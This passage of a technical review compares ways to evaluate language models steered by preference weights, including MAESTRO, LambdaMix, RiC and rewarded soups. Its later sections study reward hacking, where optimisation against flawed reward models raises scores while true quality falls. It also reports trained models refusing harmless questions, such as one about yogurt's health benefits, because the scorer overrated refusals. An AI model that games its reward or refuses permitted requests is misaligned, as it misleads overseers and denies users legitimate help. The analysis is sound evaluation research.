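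Average scores can also move in the right direction when the scores for a particular prompt do not. Karouzos and Aletras show LambdaMix's answers to a question about manipulative marketing at helpfulness weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. The helpfulness scores rise as expected, from 4.7 to 5.7 to 8.0. The harmlessness scores are 10.6, 5.8 and 7.8, so the answer became less harmful when the harmlessness weight fell from 0.5 to 0. Average harmlessness across the whole test set had no reversals. An evaluator could therefore also report the share of prompts on which the scores move the right way, which is closer to what a user notices when changing a setting.

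### Weights the model has not seen

Users may ask for weights that never appeared in training. He and colleagues also measured tau on the four random sets of unseen vectors described earlier. MOC scored 1.00 on every set for both pairs of objectives, while RiC scored between 0.6 and 1.00. The test is coarse. All the values are multiples of 0.2, as they would be with five vectors per set, where a single swapped pair lowers tau by 0.2.

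It also tests only interpolation. He and colleagues note that their training vectors include the corners, so every valid request lies between vectors the model has already seen. A harder test would leave out of training all weights between, say, 0.3 and 0.7, and check whether the scores there still change smoothly.

### When the user asks for a score

Some systems take target scores instead of weights. For these systems, the natural measure of adherence is the average distance between the requested and achieved scores. A system that scores 4 when the user asked for 3 misses by as much as one that scores 2, but the requested-weight return would count the 4 as an improvement.

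MOC takes weights as input, but its training partly treats them as reward targets. The method normalises each reward as (r − mean) / (2 × standard deviation) + 1, using running estimates, and penalises the model when its average normalised rewards are too far from the weight vector. An average reward becomes 1 on this scale, and a reward two standard deviations below average becomes 0. Hitting the target at weights (1, 0) would therefore mean average answers on the first objective and very poor ones on the second. A second term in the training objective, the weighted sum of the rewards, pushes the scores up. The penalty also tolerates a mean squared error of 0.1. If this is an average over two objectives, both rewards can miss their targets by about 0.3, or three steps of the grid, without being penalised.

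RiC also uses target scores, and at equal weights its formula sets both targets to the maximum. No model can reach that point when the objectives conflict, so measuring distance to the target would penalise RiC for missing it. The requested-weight return is a fairer measure, because the user stated weights and never saw the targets.

In *Controllable Preference Optimization* (CPO; Guo, Cui et al., 2024), by contrast, users set the targets themselves, requesting a score from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. The model is trained on these requests to minimise the distance to the target on each objective the user controls and to maximise the scores on the rest. GPT-4 then rated the model's answers from 1 to 10 on a separate benchmark for each objective. Because the requests and ratings use different scales, this test can show whether scores rise with the request, but not whether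 they match it.

When asked for 5 on helpfulness, the model scored 7.11 on helpfulness and 3.37 on harmlessness. When asked for 5 on harmlessness, it scored 4.09 on helpfulness and 7.30 on harmlessness. Guo and colleagues report an overall average of 7.69 for CPO, against 6.71 for the best rival trained on the same data. But CPO's average combines scores from three settings, each used only on the benchmark for its own objective. No single setting averages more than 6.71 across the three benchmarks, so CPO's lead depends on someone choosing the right setting for each kind of request.

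## What it takes to match separately trained or averaged models

A model can follow its requested preference weights closely and still give worse answers than the models it is meant to replace. Developers of conditioned models often claim that one model "matches" a separately trained family or a rewarded soup with a fraction of the resources. Checking that claim requires defining a match.

### What counts as a match

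A conditioned model matches a rival within a tolerance ε if, at every weight vector, its requested-weight return is at most ε below the rival's:

R_rival(w) − R_model(w) ≤ ε for every w

The smallest tolerance that works is the largest shortfall on the grid. For C and S the shortfalls are:

| Weight on first objective | C's return | S's return | C's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
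| 0.25 | 3.875 | 3.375 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 | −0.5 |
| 0.75 | 3.75 | 3.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 6 | 1.5 |

C matches S within 1.5, and S matches C within 0.5. Their means differ by only 0.25, so comparing means can miss a much larger gap at the worst weight. If C gained another 0.5 at each of the three middle weights, its mean would exceed S's, but a user who cares only about the first objective would still lose 1.5 by switching to C.

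Overlapping curves are not enough to show a match either. Reversing C's requests produces exactly the same plot, but the reversed model falls 4 short of C when all the weight is on the second objective. Equal returns can also come from different trade-offs. At equal weights, (3, 3) and (0, 6) have the same return, so a developer who cares about the difference should require the margin on each objective separately.

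The tolerance has to be a gap that users would barely notice. If a reward model follows the Bradley–Terry formula and its output has not been rescaled, a gap of 0.1 on one objective means people prefer the higher-scoring answer about 52.5% of the time, and a gap of 0.5 means about 62%. The conversion doesn't work for scorers that weren't trained on pairs of answers, such as the humour classifier.

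Noise makes superiority harder to show, but it can make two models look matched when they aren't. A test on fifty prompts will rarely find a significant difference between two models, so "no significant difference" is weak evidence of a match. The evaluator should instead check that the upper confidence limit on the shortfall is below ε at every weight vector. If each of the eleven checks uses a one-sided 95% limit and all must pass, the chance of wrongly declaring a match is at most 5%. This requires no correction for multiple tests, because a wrong declaration requires an error at the weight vector where the true shortfall is largest.

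The theorem by Lee and colleagues on approximate Pareto optimality relies on a match of this kind, but with the best attainable return rather than the rival's return. They note that the largest gap on the grid between MAESTRO and a separately trained family is a lower bound on the theorem's tolerance. The true tolerance may be larger, because the family may fall short of the best attainable return and the worst weight vector may lie between grid points. They do not report the gap as a number, and say only that the plotted fronts match.

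### Why separate training is not a ceiling

Researchers often treat separately trained models as an upper bound on the conditioned model's performance. Fixing the conditioned model's weight vector gives an ordinary model, which separate training at that weight vector could in principle have found. The best separately trained model therefore can't have a lower return than the conditioned one.

The argument is about the best model that separate training could find, but a real training run usually falls short of it. A conditioned model scores higher than a separately trained one at a given weight vector whenever it gets closer to that best model's score. The argument also assumes that both kinds of training search the same set of models, which is false if the conditioned model has more trainable parameters.

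Zhong and colleagues compared Panacea with eleven separately trained models, one for each vector on the usual grid. They used reinforcement learning on the BeaverTails data, starting from a fine-tuned Llama 1 with 7 billion parameters. Panacea's front was better and smoother than that of the separate models, which they describe as commonly considered the upper bound. They suggest that learning about one objective helped Panacea with the other, which can't happen when the models are trained separately.

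That explanation is plausible, since every update to Panacea's shared parameters draws on many weight vectors. But separate runs that stopped too early or had poorly chosen settings would produce the same plot. Training the separate models for longer would help distinguish these explanations, because a gap caused by early stopping should shrink. The evidence is also thin, since only one plot, for one starting model, compares Panacea with the separate models. The repeat with three seeds on Llama 2 compares it only with rewarded soups.

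An evaluator can check a family for weak runs without new training by computing every model's return at every weight vector. In S, as shown earlier, the model for (0, 1) has a higher return at (0.25, 0.75) than the model meant for that weight vector. If S were a separately trained family, the run for (0.25, 0.75) would have missed a better model that another run found. For models trained with a penalty for leaving the starting model, the evaluator should subtract the penalty before comparing, because a model with a higher raw return may only have moved further from the starting model.

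A better estimate of the ceiling is the highest penalised return that any available model reaches at each weight vector, including the conditioned model run at other settings.

### MAESTRO against soups and other conditioned models

Lee and colleagues ran the most careful of these comparisons. They started every method from the same Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and gave every method the same type and size of adapter. The reinforcement-learning methods used PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model. BeaverTails supplied about 30,000 training prompts and 3,000 test prompts. Their hypervolumes on the usual eleven weight vectors, with standard deviations over the five seeds, were:

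| Method | Harmless–helpful | Humour–helpful | Summary–faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.590 ± 0.221 | 8.867 ± 0.279 | 1.478 ± 0.111 |
| Bone Soups | 9.475 ± 0.107 | 6.976 ± 0.373 | 1.470 ± 0.026 |
| Rewarded soup | 8.790 ± 0.083 | 5.540 ± 0.137 | 0.923 ± 0.024 |
| Panacea | 7.717 ± 0.320 | 4.464 ± 0.093 | 0.790 ± 0.019 |
| RiC | 6.603 ± 0.220 | 4.547 ± 0.493 | 1.321 ± 0.035 |

MAESTRO leads Bone Soups by 1.1 on harmlessness and helpfulness, about ten standard errors of the difference. It leads by 27% on humour and helpfulness, although Lee and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable on that pair when they discuss the plots. Its lead on summaries is 0.008, with a standard error of about 0.05, which is too small to distinguish the two methods.

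Mean requested-weight returns give a similar picture:

| Method | Harmless–helpful | Humour–helpful | Summary–faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 1.320 | 1.505 | 0.604 |
| Bone Soups | 1.124 | 1.232 | 0.645 |
| Rewarded soup | 0.976 | 0.995 | 0.329 |
| Panacea | 0.766 | 0.766 | 0.670 |
| RiC | 0.828 | 0.901 | 0.331 |

On summaries, MAESTRO comes third. Its deficit against Bone Soups is about two standard errors, and its deficit against Panacea is larger.

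MAESTRO has better averages than the soups on the two assistant pairs, but it does not closely match them at every weight vector. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the worst-case returns and preference gaps reported earlier imply that the highest return at any weight vector is 1.92 for MAESTRO and 2.41 for Bone Soups. MAESTRO therefore falls short by at least 0.49 at the weight vector where Bone Soups does best. The same calculation gives a shortfall of at least 0.40 against the rewarded soup. For humour and helpfulness, the minimum shortfalls are 0.29 against Bone Soups and 0.16 against the rewarded soup.

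These losses probably occur at the ends of the grid. Lee and colleagues note that MAESTRO's return is far higher there than in the middle, but at the ends a rewarded soup is a model trained on one objective. A developer whose users mostly want one quality could therefore do better with the soup, even though MAESTRO scores better on hypervolume, the mean and the worst case.

Lee and colleagues leave the separately trained models out of their five-seed tables but plot them, and conclude that MAESTRO matches or exceeds them. Readers can see from a plot whether two curves lie close together, but they cannot compute the shortfall at each weight vector or tell how much the curves would move with another seed.

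Cost may explain the omission. These are the GPU hours for training each method on harmlessness and helpfulness, on the same type of GPU:

| Method | What the developer trains | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Separately trained family | Eleven models | 101.94 |
| Panacea | One model, several epochs | 20.37 |
| RiC | One model, in several stages | 20.12 |
| Bone Soups | Two models | at least 18.78 |
| Rewarded soup | Two models | 18.53 |
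| MAESTRO | One model, one epoch | 8.95 |

Training the family of separate models over five seeds would take about 510 GPU hours, against 45 for MAESTRO. One separate model takes about 9.3 GPU hours, slightly more than a MAESTRO run, so nearly all the saving comes from training fewer models. The saving grows with the number of trade-offs the developer wants to offer, and there is almost none for a single fixed trade-off. For three objectives with weights in steps of 0.1, the family would need 66 models, or about 610 GPU hours for one seed if each took as long to train.

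He and colleagues make a similar claim for MOC. They say training it takes about as much compute as ordinary reinforcement learning on a single objective. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on one workstation GPU, and report higher hypervolume than the methods they tested against.

### LambdaMix against separate models, routing and merging

Karouzos and Aletras measured how LambdaMix compares with separately trained models, using four starting models and three tasks: balancing helpfulness against harmlessness, solving maths problems while following format instructions, and rewriting comments to hide personal details. They trained two separate families of five models each, one with the GRPO algorithm and one with GDPO, a variant that standardises each reward before weighting it.

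They also adapted HoE (hierarchical mixture of experts), which trains a small router to choose among existing adapters according to the weights. Their version routes among the adapters for the two objectives and a merged midpoint. The column for weights in the prompt is their version of CLP's prompt-conditioned variant, and the soup merges the two GDPO adapters from the ends of the grid. The hypervolumes are:

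| Task and starting model | LambdaMix | Better separate family | HoE | Rewarded soup | Weights in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful–harmless, Olmo 3 7B | 0.763 | 0.471 | 0.784 | 0.624 | 0.440 |
| Helpful–harmless, Qwen3 4B | 0.791 | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.737 | 0.747 |
| Helpful–harmless, Qwen3.5 9B | 0.874 | 0.741 | 0.760 | 0.743 | 0.776 |
| Helpful–harmless, Qwen3.6 27B | 0.855 | 0.752 | 0.766 | 0.748 | 0.796 |
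| Maths–instructions, Olmo 3 7B | 0.529 | 0.450 | 0.558 | 0.414 | 0.404 |
| Maths–instructions, Qwen3 4B | 0.656 | 0.593 | 0.581 | 0.593 | 0.534 |
| Maths–instructions, Qwen3.5 9B | 0.810 | 0.695 | 0.686 | 0.685 | 0.522 |
| Maths–instructions, Qwen3.6 27B | 0.890 | 0.830 | 0.823 | 0.796 | 0.572 |
| Rewriting, Qwen3.5 9B | 0.386 | 0.426 | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.332 |
| Rewriting, Qwen3.6 27B | 0.446 | 0.441 | 0.368 | 0.360 | 0.353 |

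LambdaMix beats the separate families in nine rows out of ten. It loses to HoE on both tasks with Olmo, and to all but one of the alternatives when the 9-billion-parameter model rewrites comments. Each result is a single figure without a spread over seeds, so the small differences may not replicate.

The model with preference weights in its prompt does worse than a family of separately trained models in eight rows. On maths with the largest model, changing the weights varies accuracy across a range of 0.75 for the GDPO family but only 0.07 for the prompted model. Whether one model can replace several therefore depends heavily on how it is given the weights. MAESTRO also puts them in the prompt and does much better in its own study, which suggests that the training matters too.

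On rewriting with the 9-billion-parameter model, LambdaMix without reward normalisation overtakes HoE, with a hypervolume of 0.438 and a lead of 0.0085. But choosing between two versions after seeing the test scores favours LambdaMix, since most of its rivals had only one version. The lead is also so small that changing one privacy verdict among the 111 test comments, at this version's most private setting, would shift the hypervolume by about as much.

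### What the lead over separate models consists of

At equal weights with the 9-billion-parameter model, LambdaMix scores 5.59 on helpfulness and 8.49 on harmlessness. The GDPO model trained for those weights scores 5.04 and 7.75, so separate training does not set an upper limit on the scores.

LambdaMix had more parameters to train than each separate model, though. Each separate model has one adapter of rank 8, where the rank limits how complicated a change the adapter can make to a layer. LambdaMix has two such adapters, so at equal weights its change to a layer can have a rank of up to 16, which means separate training searched a smaller set of models.

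The control model described earlier kept its mixture and reward weights fixed at one half throughout training, which amounts to separate training with LambdaMix's design. Its hypervolume was 0.820, against 0.741 for the better separate family and 0.874 for LambdaMix. A model that had learned almost no steering therefore achieved about 60% of LambdaMix's lead over that family. This part of the lead may come from the extra parameters, or from a design that suits the shared training settings better. A fairer separate family would use the same two-adapter design for each of its five models.

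Each family also had five evaluated points, while LambdaMix had eleven. More points between the ends could raise a family's hypervolume by at most the area of the rectangle that its existing scores span. For the GDPO family on helpfulness and harmlessness with the same starting model, this area is 0.0009 after rescaling and LambdaMix leads by 0.133, so the difference in the number of points can't explain the lead. On maths with the 27-billion-parameter model, the area is 0.19 and the lead is only 0.06, so the difference could explain a good part of it. Evaluating LambdaMix at the family's five weight vectors would settle the matter without further training.

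The Olmo results for helpfulness and harmlessness are inconsistent. The rewarded soup merges the adapters of two members of the GDPO family, so it should be identical to those members at the ends of the grid. The soup's helpfulness score rises by 2.95 from one end to the other, so the family's scores should span at least that much, but the reported span is 0.53. Either the soup used adapters from other runs or one set of figures is wrong. The 0.471 for separate training on Olmo is weak evidence until someone explains the difference.

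The cost figures favour LambdaMix more clearly. Karouzos and Aletras count the answers generated in training and the adapter parameters the developer must store, for the 9-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Training runs | Answers generated | Stored parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1 | 32,000 | 13.2 million |
| Weights in the prompt | 1 | 32,000 | 6.6 million |
| Merging two models | 2 | 64,000 | 13.2 million |
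| HoE | 3 stages | 96,000 | 19.9 million |
| Separate family | 5 | 160,000 | 33.1 million |

They did not measure elapsed time. The number of answers is a fair proxy for it when answers have similar lengths, but methods also differ in how much computation each answer takes.

### When competitors build the rival

Most of these comparisons include methods that a competing team has rebuilt. The rebuilt versions often do much worse than the originals:

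| Method | Its developers' result | A competitor's result |
|---|---|---|
| Panacea | Hypervolume of 840 against 519 for a rewarded soup | 7.72 against 8.79 for a rewarded soup |
| MO-ODPO | A front that spreads widely | A collapsed front |
| MOC | Better hypervolume than the rivals it was tested against | Worse hypervolume than the untrained model on two of four starting models |
| Bone Soups | Best with β = 0.6 | A collapsed front with β = 0.6 |

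The disagreement over Panacea is the most striking, because both experiments used BeaverTails and a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Zhong and colleagues found Panacea 62% ahead of the rewarded soup, while Lee and colleagues found the soup 14% ahead. The reward models and training settings differed. Lee and colleagues also had no code for Panacea or MO-ODPO that would run in their setting, so they reimplemented both. Choices such as the scaling factor of 512 that Panacea's developers applied to its adapters can be hard to carry over to another set-up.

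Lee and colleagues tried to give these competing methods a fair chance by testing three learning rates for each. For MO-ODPO, they also tested three values for the concentration of the training weights and two for the strength of its penalty. They chose the settings on prompts outside the final test set, but MO-ODPO still collapsed.

Karouzos and Aletras use the same optimisation set-up for every method, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. This treats the methods equally, but the setting may suit some far better than others. On helpfulness and harmlessness with the 9-billion-parameter model, their version of Panacea raised hypervolume only from 0.685 for the untrained model to 0.691. With Olmo and with the 4-billion-parameter model, their version of MOC ended below the untrained model. These results are weak evidence of how well Panacea and MOC can perform.

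Before using a reimplemented method as a baseline, an evaluator should reproduce at least one result from its original paper, such as its lead over a rewarded soup. If that fails, the evaluator should state that the comparison applies only to their implementation. Results from the original developers are instead biased toward their method, because they know it best and have the least reason to tune its competitors.

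### Tuning

A fair comparison gives each method the same number of attempts at finding good settings. MO-ODPO's sweep contains 18 combinations if every one is tried. Developers who refine a new method over months have usually made far more attempts than that, even when their paper reports only a few.

The results for Bone Soups depend heavily on one setting, β. Lee and colleagues used 0.7 instead of the recommended 0.6, where the method's front collapsed. This helped Bone Soups, which at 0.7 was the strongest of MAESTRO's rivals on most measures. They also left out its final extrapolation step, because the released code tunes that step on validation data that overlap with the training data. Leaving it out avoids an unfair advantage, but we don't know how the complete method would have done. Tuning the step on separate data would have been better.

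They then trained MAESTRO and Bone Soups at three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest. The fronts moved and changed length, but MAESTRO's was better at every rate, so the ranking is less likely to be the result of one favorable learning rate.

### Compute

Equal compute can mean the same total for every method or the same amount for every training run. Lee and colleagues trained MAESTRO with about as much compute as one separately trained model, so the whole family of separate models used about eleven times as much. Matching the family with a tenth of its compute is impressive, but it doesn't show how good either method could become.

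If both methods got the same total compute, each of the family's eleven models could train for only about 0.8 GPU hours and would probably perform poorly. The conditioned model could instead get the family's 102 hours, or about eleven epochs. The extra training might widen its lead or make it overfit to the reward models. Plotting the mean and the largest shortfall against GPU hours would cover both meanings of equal compute and show whether each method was still improving when training stopped.

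A soup adds work after training because its parameters differ for every vector of preference weights, so a server with many users has to keep or rebuild many versions of the model. A model that takes its preference weights from the prompt can answer requests with different weights together. Karouzos and Aletras point out that LambdaMix's mixture can be merged into the starting model for a fixed weight vector, which removes the extra computation for that vector but again requires many versions of the model when weights vary between users.

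### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Comparing methods trained with different values of the β penalty is also unfair, because a smaller β makes higher scores easier to reach. Lee and colleagues used a β of 0.2 for the methods they trained with PPO, but argue that the same value can restrain a conditioned model more than the models it is compared with.

The argument starts with a conditioned model that ignores its weights. With two objectives, each has an average weight of one half over training. The best such model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp((r₁ + r₂) / (2β)), while a model trained only on the first objective multiplies it by exp(r₁ / β). The first objective therefore counts half as much in the conditioned model's exponent. Halving β for the conditioned model corrects this. With m objectives and evenly spread weights, β is divided by m.

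The correction is exact only for a model that ignores its preference weights. A model that follows them perfectly is already optimized for an objective at full strength when the request puts all the weight on it, so lowering β would give it an advantage over the separate models. Real models lie in between. When Lee and colleagues reduced β in this way, MAESTRO's fronts improved, which they take as a sign that the model had not fully learned to use its weights. They also raised the target distance from the starting model, which training aims for by adjusting the penalty, and acknowledge that this may explain part of the improvement.

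Lee and colleagues split the tolerance in their theorem into two parts: the return lost because the penalty keeps even an ideal model near its starting point, and the return lost by using one model for all the weight vectors. The first part is the same for methods with the same β, starting model and rewards, so only the second bears on whether one model can replace many.

An evaluator can isolate it by comparing models that have moved equally far from the starting model, measured by the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over each model's own answers. When a model takes its preference weights from the prompt, this distance depends on whether the starting model is given them too. MAESTRO's penalty measures distance from the starting model given the same weights, so it doesn't penalize any steering that the prompt alone produces. Measuring every method's distance from the starting model without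 the weights would put them on the same scale.

### Comparing the model with the separately trained policy

Hypervolume treats the separately trained family as one more rival. PoEM, another method in this area, comes with an alternative that treats the separately trained policy as the target. It measures how much of that policy's reward gain a model recovers and how far the model is from the policy. (A policy is a model viewed as a set of probabilities over answers.)

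The recovered gain can be written as

G(w) = (R_model(w) − R_start(w)) / (R_separate(w) − R_start(w)),

where R_start(w) is the weighted return of the model before training. If the starting model has a return of 2, the separately trained model 4 and the conditioned model 3.7, the conditioned model recovers 85% of the gain. Adding a constant to every score on one objective raises all three returns equally and leaves G unchanged, which solves the problem of arbitrary zero points. Changing the scale of one objective still alters G, except at the ends of the grid.

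A tolerance stated as a share of the gain is also easier to interpret than one in reward units. A developer might require at least 95% of the gain at every weight vector. G becomes unstable when separate training gains little, as may happen when the objectives hardly conflict with the starting model's behavior. If separate training raised the return by only 0.05, noise of 0.02 in the conditioned model's return would change G by 40 percentage points.

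Two models can earn the same average reward with very different answers, for instance if one has learned to exploit a fault in the reward model. It therefore helps to also measure the distance between their answer distributions, commonly with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To estimate it, the evaluator samples answers from the separately trained model and averages log(π_separate(y|x) / π_model(y|x, w)) over them. The divergence is zero only if the two models assign the same probabilities to every answer.

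Two models must have similar returns if the divergence D between them is small. If the weighted score always lies in a range of width B, their returns differ by at most B × √(D / 2), which is a tenth of the range when D = 0.02. This bound soon becomes useless as D grows. Divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer, so an average of 0.05 per token gives 6.4 over 128 tokens, and the bound is then wider than the range of possible scores. At that divergence, the only way to tell whether the models match is to measure their returns.

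Flaws in the separate runs distort both measures. If those runs stopped too early, as some of the results above suggest, a conditioned model can recover more than 100% of the gain, and a large distance from the separately trained policy may mean that the conditioned model is better. The evaluator should therefore check for weak runs before using the separately trained models as a target, and report the returns alongside the recovered gain.

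## How the verdict depends on the reward models

Each axis of the plot shows the scores from one reward model, and developers usually train their methods on the same reward models that they later use for testing. A conditioned model can therefore outscore other models because its answers are better, or because it has learned to produce answers that those reward models overrate. The comparisons so far do not account for the second possibility.

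### What fitting leaves undetermined

Yang and colleagues give the loss that fits a reward model to people's choices between two answers, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here y_w is the preferred answer to prompt x and y_l is the rejected one. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 higher, and 0.13 if it scores 2 higher.

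If we add a constant c(x), which can differ between prompts, to the score of every answer to prompt x, the loss doesn't change, because the constant cancels when we subtract one answer's score from another's. A reward model might score answers about recipes around 4 and answers about weapons around −2, and this gap may mean nothing, because no training pair compared an answer about recipes with one about weapons.

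The constants don't affect comparisons between methods that answer the same prompts, because each method's average includes the same extra amount, (1/n) Σⱼ c(xⱼ), which cancels when the evaluator subtracts one average from another. They matter when the prompts differ, for example when a paper compares its own averages with those from an earlier paper that used another sample of the test set.

A reward model's scores can include a constant that differs from prompt to prompt, and these constants matter more to RiC than to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning compares answers to the same prompt, so a constant doesn't change which answer is best. RiC writes the scores into its training prompts and learns from them directly. Yang and colleagues standardise each objective over the whole dataset to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, which doesn't remove the differences between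 prompts. A high score in a RiC prompt can therefore mean a good answer or just a prompt with a high constant. The model also sees the prompt, so it could in principle learn to allow for this.

The loss sets the scale of the rewards by how consistently people choose one answer over another, not by how much the difference matters to them. If 90% of people prefer one answer on harmlessness, the fitted reward gap is 2.2, and if 60% prefer one on helpfulness, it is 0.4. The harmlessness gap is over five times larger, though users may care more about helpfulness. Training time can also change the scale, because a reward model that already ranks all its training pairs correctly can reduce the loss further by making every gap larger.

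The scale of each reward affects what a weight vector means. If harmlessness scores vary twice as much as helpfulness scores, equal weights on the raw scores give harmlessness about twice as much influence. RiC standardises each objective, and MO-ODPO rescales each reward to roughly 0 to 1. Lee and colleagues say that without this rescaling, the reward that varies most would determine which answer MO-ODPO treats as better. MAESTRO chooses its training weights using rescaled scores but trains the model on the raw weighted sum. Equal weights therefore don't mean quite the same thing for each method, and a requested-weight return in raw units favours methods trained on the raw sum.

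### What the usual scorers are

Lee and colleagues use these five scorers for training and for their main tests:

| Objective | Scorer | What the score is |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-2 large, trained on the harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF | Preference score |
| Helpfulness | GPT-2 large, trained on the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF | Preference score |
| Humour | Classifier that separates humorous from other text | Logit of the humorous class |
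| Summary quality | GPT-2, trained on human comparisons of Reddit summaries | Preference score |
| Faithfulness | Detector of unfaithful summaries, built on the language model BART | Logit of the faithful class |

Several papers use these scorers. Lee and colleagues credit the harmlessness and helpfulness models to the paper that introduced RiC. *MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same helpfulness model and humour classifier. Agreement between papers that share a scorer is weaker evidence than it looks, because a fault in the scorer affects all of them in the same way.

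GPT-2 large, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 0.8 billion parameters, while the models it scores here have 7 billion or more. A scorer that small may give a good score to an answer that a person would reject at once.

The classifier scores have to be interpreted differently, because a humour classifier learns to tell humorous text from other text. A higher logit means that the classifier assigns a higher probability to the text being humorous, not that the text is funnier. The instructions that Lee and colleagues give MAESTRO before each prompt describe humour as brief and casual, with quick clarifying questions or playful asides. That is a fair description of what the classifier rewards, but few users who ask for humour would have clarifying questions in mind.

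Using one class's logit as the reward can cause a further problem. If a classifier has one logit for each of two classes, its training determines only the difference between them. The classifier could add the same amount to both logits without changing any prediction, and this amount could vary from answer to answer. Unlike a constant for each prompt, it would not cancel when two methods are compared on the same prompts. Subtracting one logit from the other removes it.

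### Why one scorer for training and testing is a problem

We can think of a reward model's score as the quality we care about plus an error. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, including both good answers and answers that the reward model overrates. If we then evaluate the language model with the same reward model, the increase in overrated answers also counts as progress.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a model that can give three answers to a prompt. The starting model gives the first two with probability 0.49 each and the third with probability 0.02. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a feature unrelated to quality, which is 1 for the third answer and 0 for the others. The rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest. The reward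 still looks sound on the starting model's answers because it ranks the two common ones correctly.

Fully optimised training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward / β), as before, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation:

| Model | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
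| β = 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The reward rises at every step, while the true quality rises at first and then falls well below its starting value. An evaluator who saw only the reward column would choose the worst model.

Methods differ in how strongly they optimise the score, and reinforcement learning optimises it directly. If a scorer overrates an answer by 2 points and β is 0.2, the value Lee and colleagues used, fully optimised training with all the weight on that objective would multiply the answer's probability by about 22,000 relative to an equally good answer that the scorer rates correctly. The factor is about 150 with half the weight on that objective and 2.7 with a tenth. Real training stops far short of this, but a single scorer's errors should still matter most at the ends of the front, where one objective has all the weight.

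RiC uses supervised training to imitate existing answers. When a user's weights translate into a request for the maximum score, it imitates the answers that scored highest in its training data, some of which did so because of the reward model's errors. Yang and colleagues then generate 20,000 new answers and discard those at or below the 70th percentile on every objective. This selection applies weaker optimization pressure than reinforcement learning, but it still favours overrated answers.

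A rewarded soup combines both situations. The models at its two ends are each trained by reinforcement learning on one scorer at full strength. The developer makes the models in between by averaging the parameters of those two, so no scorer influences the merged models directly. A merged model may keep weaker versions of the tricks the end models learned, or lose them, because averaging can remove a trick that only one end model learned. Re-scoring may therefore hurt a soup more at its ends than in the middle.

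### Research on over-optimisation

Training past the point where true quality stops rising is known as over-optimisation. As *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recounts, the standard experiments, from 2023, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and optimised answers against a smaller reward model. They tested both PPO and best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one the smaller model scores highest. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued.

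*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the gap between the two scores grew predictably with the strength of optimisation. It also describes the same pattern in direct preference optimisation, which learns straight from preference pairs without a separate reward model, even before the first pass through the training data was complete.

Newer results show the same pattern with other kinds of scorer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies training in which the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. On a medical task, the training score and an independent score, measured on prompts from a different benchmark, rose together for about 240 training steps. The independent score then peaked at 31.2% and began to fall while the training score kept rising to 72%, which widened the gap between them from 29 to 44 points. On a science task, the independent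 score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The fall matters more than the size of the gap, because the independent prompts may be harder.

Checking a reward model on held-out human comparisons does not rule this out. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that a reward model must also be reliable for the unusual answers that optimisation leads to. It lists repetitive, very long and stylistically exaggerated answers among those that score well but people judge poorly. In the three-answer example, a test on ordinary pairs would almost never include the bad answer.

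*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* reports that combining several reward models conservatively can substantially reduce over-optimisation, especially when the human labels are noisy. But some failures remain even when the reward models come from different pretraining runs, because all of them share the same fault.

### MAESTRO under held-out scorers

A held-out scorer is a reward model for the same objective that played no part in training. Lee and colleagues used held-out scorers to check their results on harmlessness and helpfulness. They rescored the answers that every method had already produced on BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, using one new reward model per objective. Because the answers are the same, any change in the methods' ranking comes from the scorers.

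MAESTRO still had the outermost front on both datasets. RiC's front fell well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues conclude that MAESTRO learned the objectives themselves, while RiC fitted its particular reward models. They attribute this to RiC's training, which teaches the model to reproduce those reward models' scores.

This is good evidence that MAESTRO's lead did not come only from exploiting the training scorers, because such a lead should have shrunk or reversed under the new ones. The result for RiC is more surprising, because reinforcement learning optimizes harder against a scorer than imitation does. Lee and colleagues' explanation is possible, but there are others. RiC already had the lowest hypervolume of the five methods on BeaverTails under the training scorers, so part of its fall may only reflect that it was already weak. At equal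 weights, RiC also requests the maximum score on both objectives, a combination that is rare in its training data, and the resulting answers may be poor in ways that only the new scorers detect.

The size of each change would help to separate these explanations, but Lee and colleagues show the re-scored fronts as plots, without hypervolumes or returns. Readers can see the order of the curves but can't tell how much of MAESTRO's lead remained.

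### The yogurt refusals

The HH-RLHF results also exposed a fault in the training scorer for harmlessness. When the weights favoured harmlessness, the trained models refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training scorer gave these refusals high scores, but the held-out scorer gave them low ones, and the two scores for the same answer could have opposite signs.

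The data is a plausible cause. The harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF come largely from conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, where refusing is often the better reply. A reward model trained on them could learn to score refusals highly without learning when they are appropriate. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) documents a similar case, in which a reward model learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, which often begin refusals.

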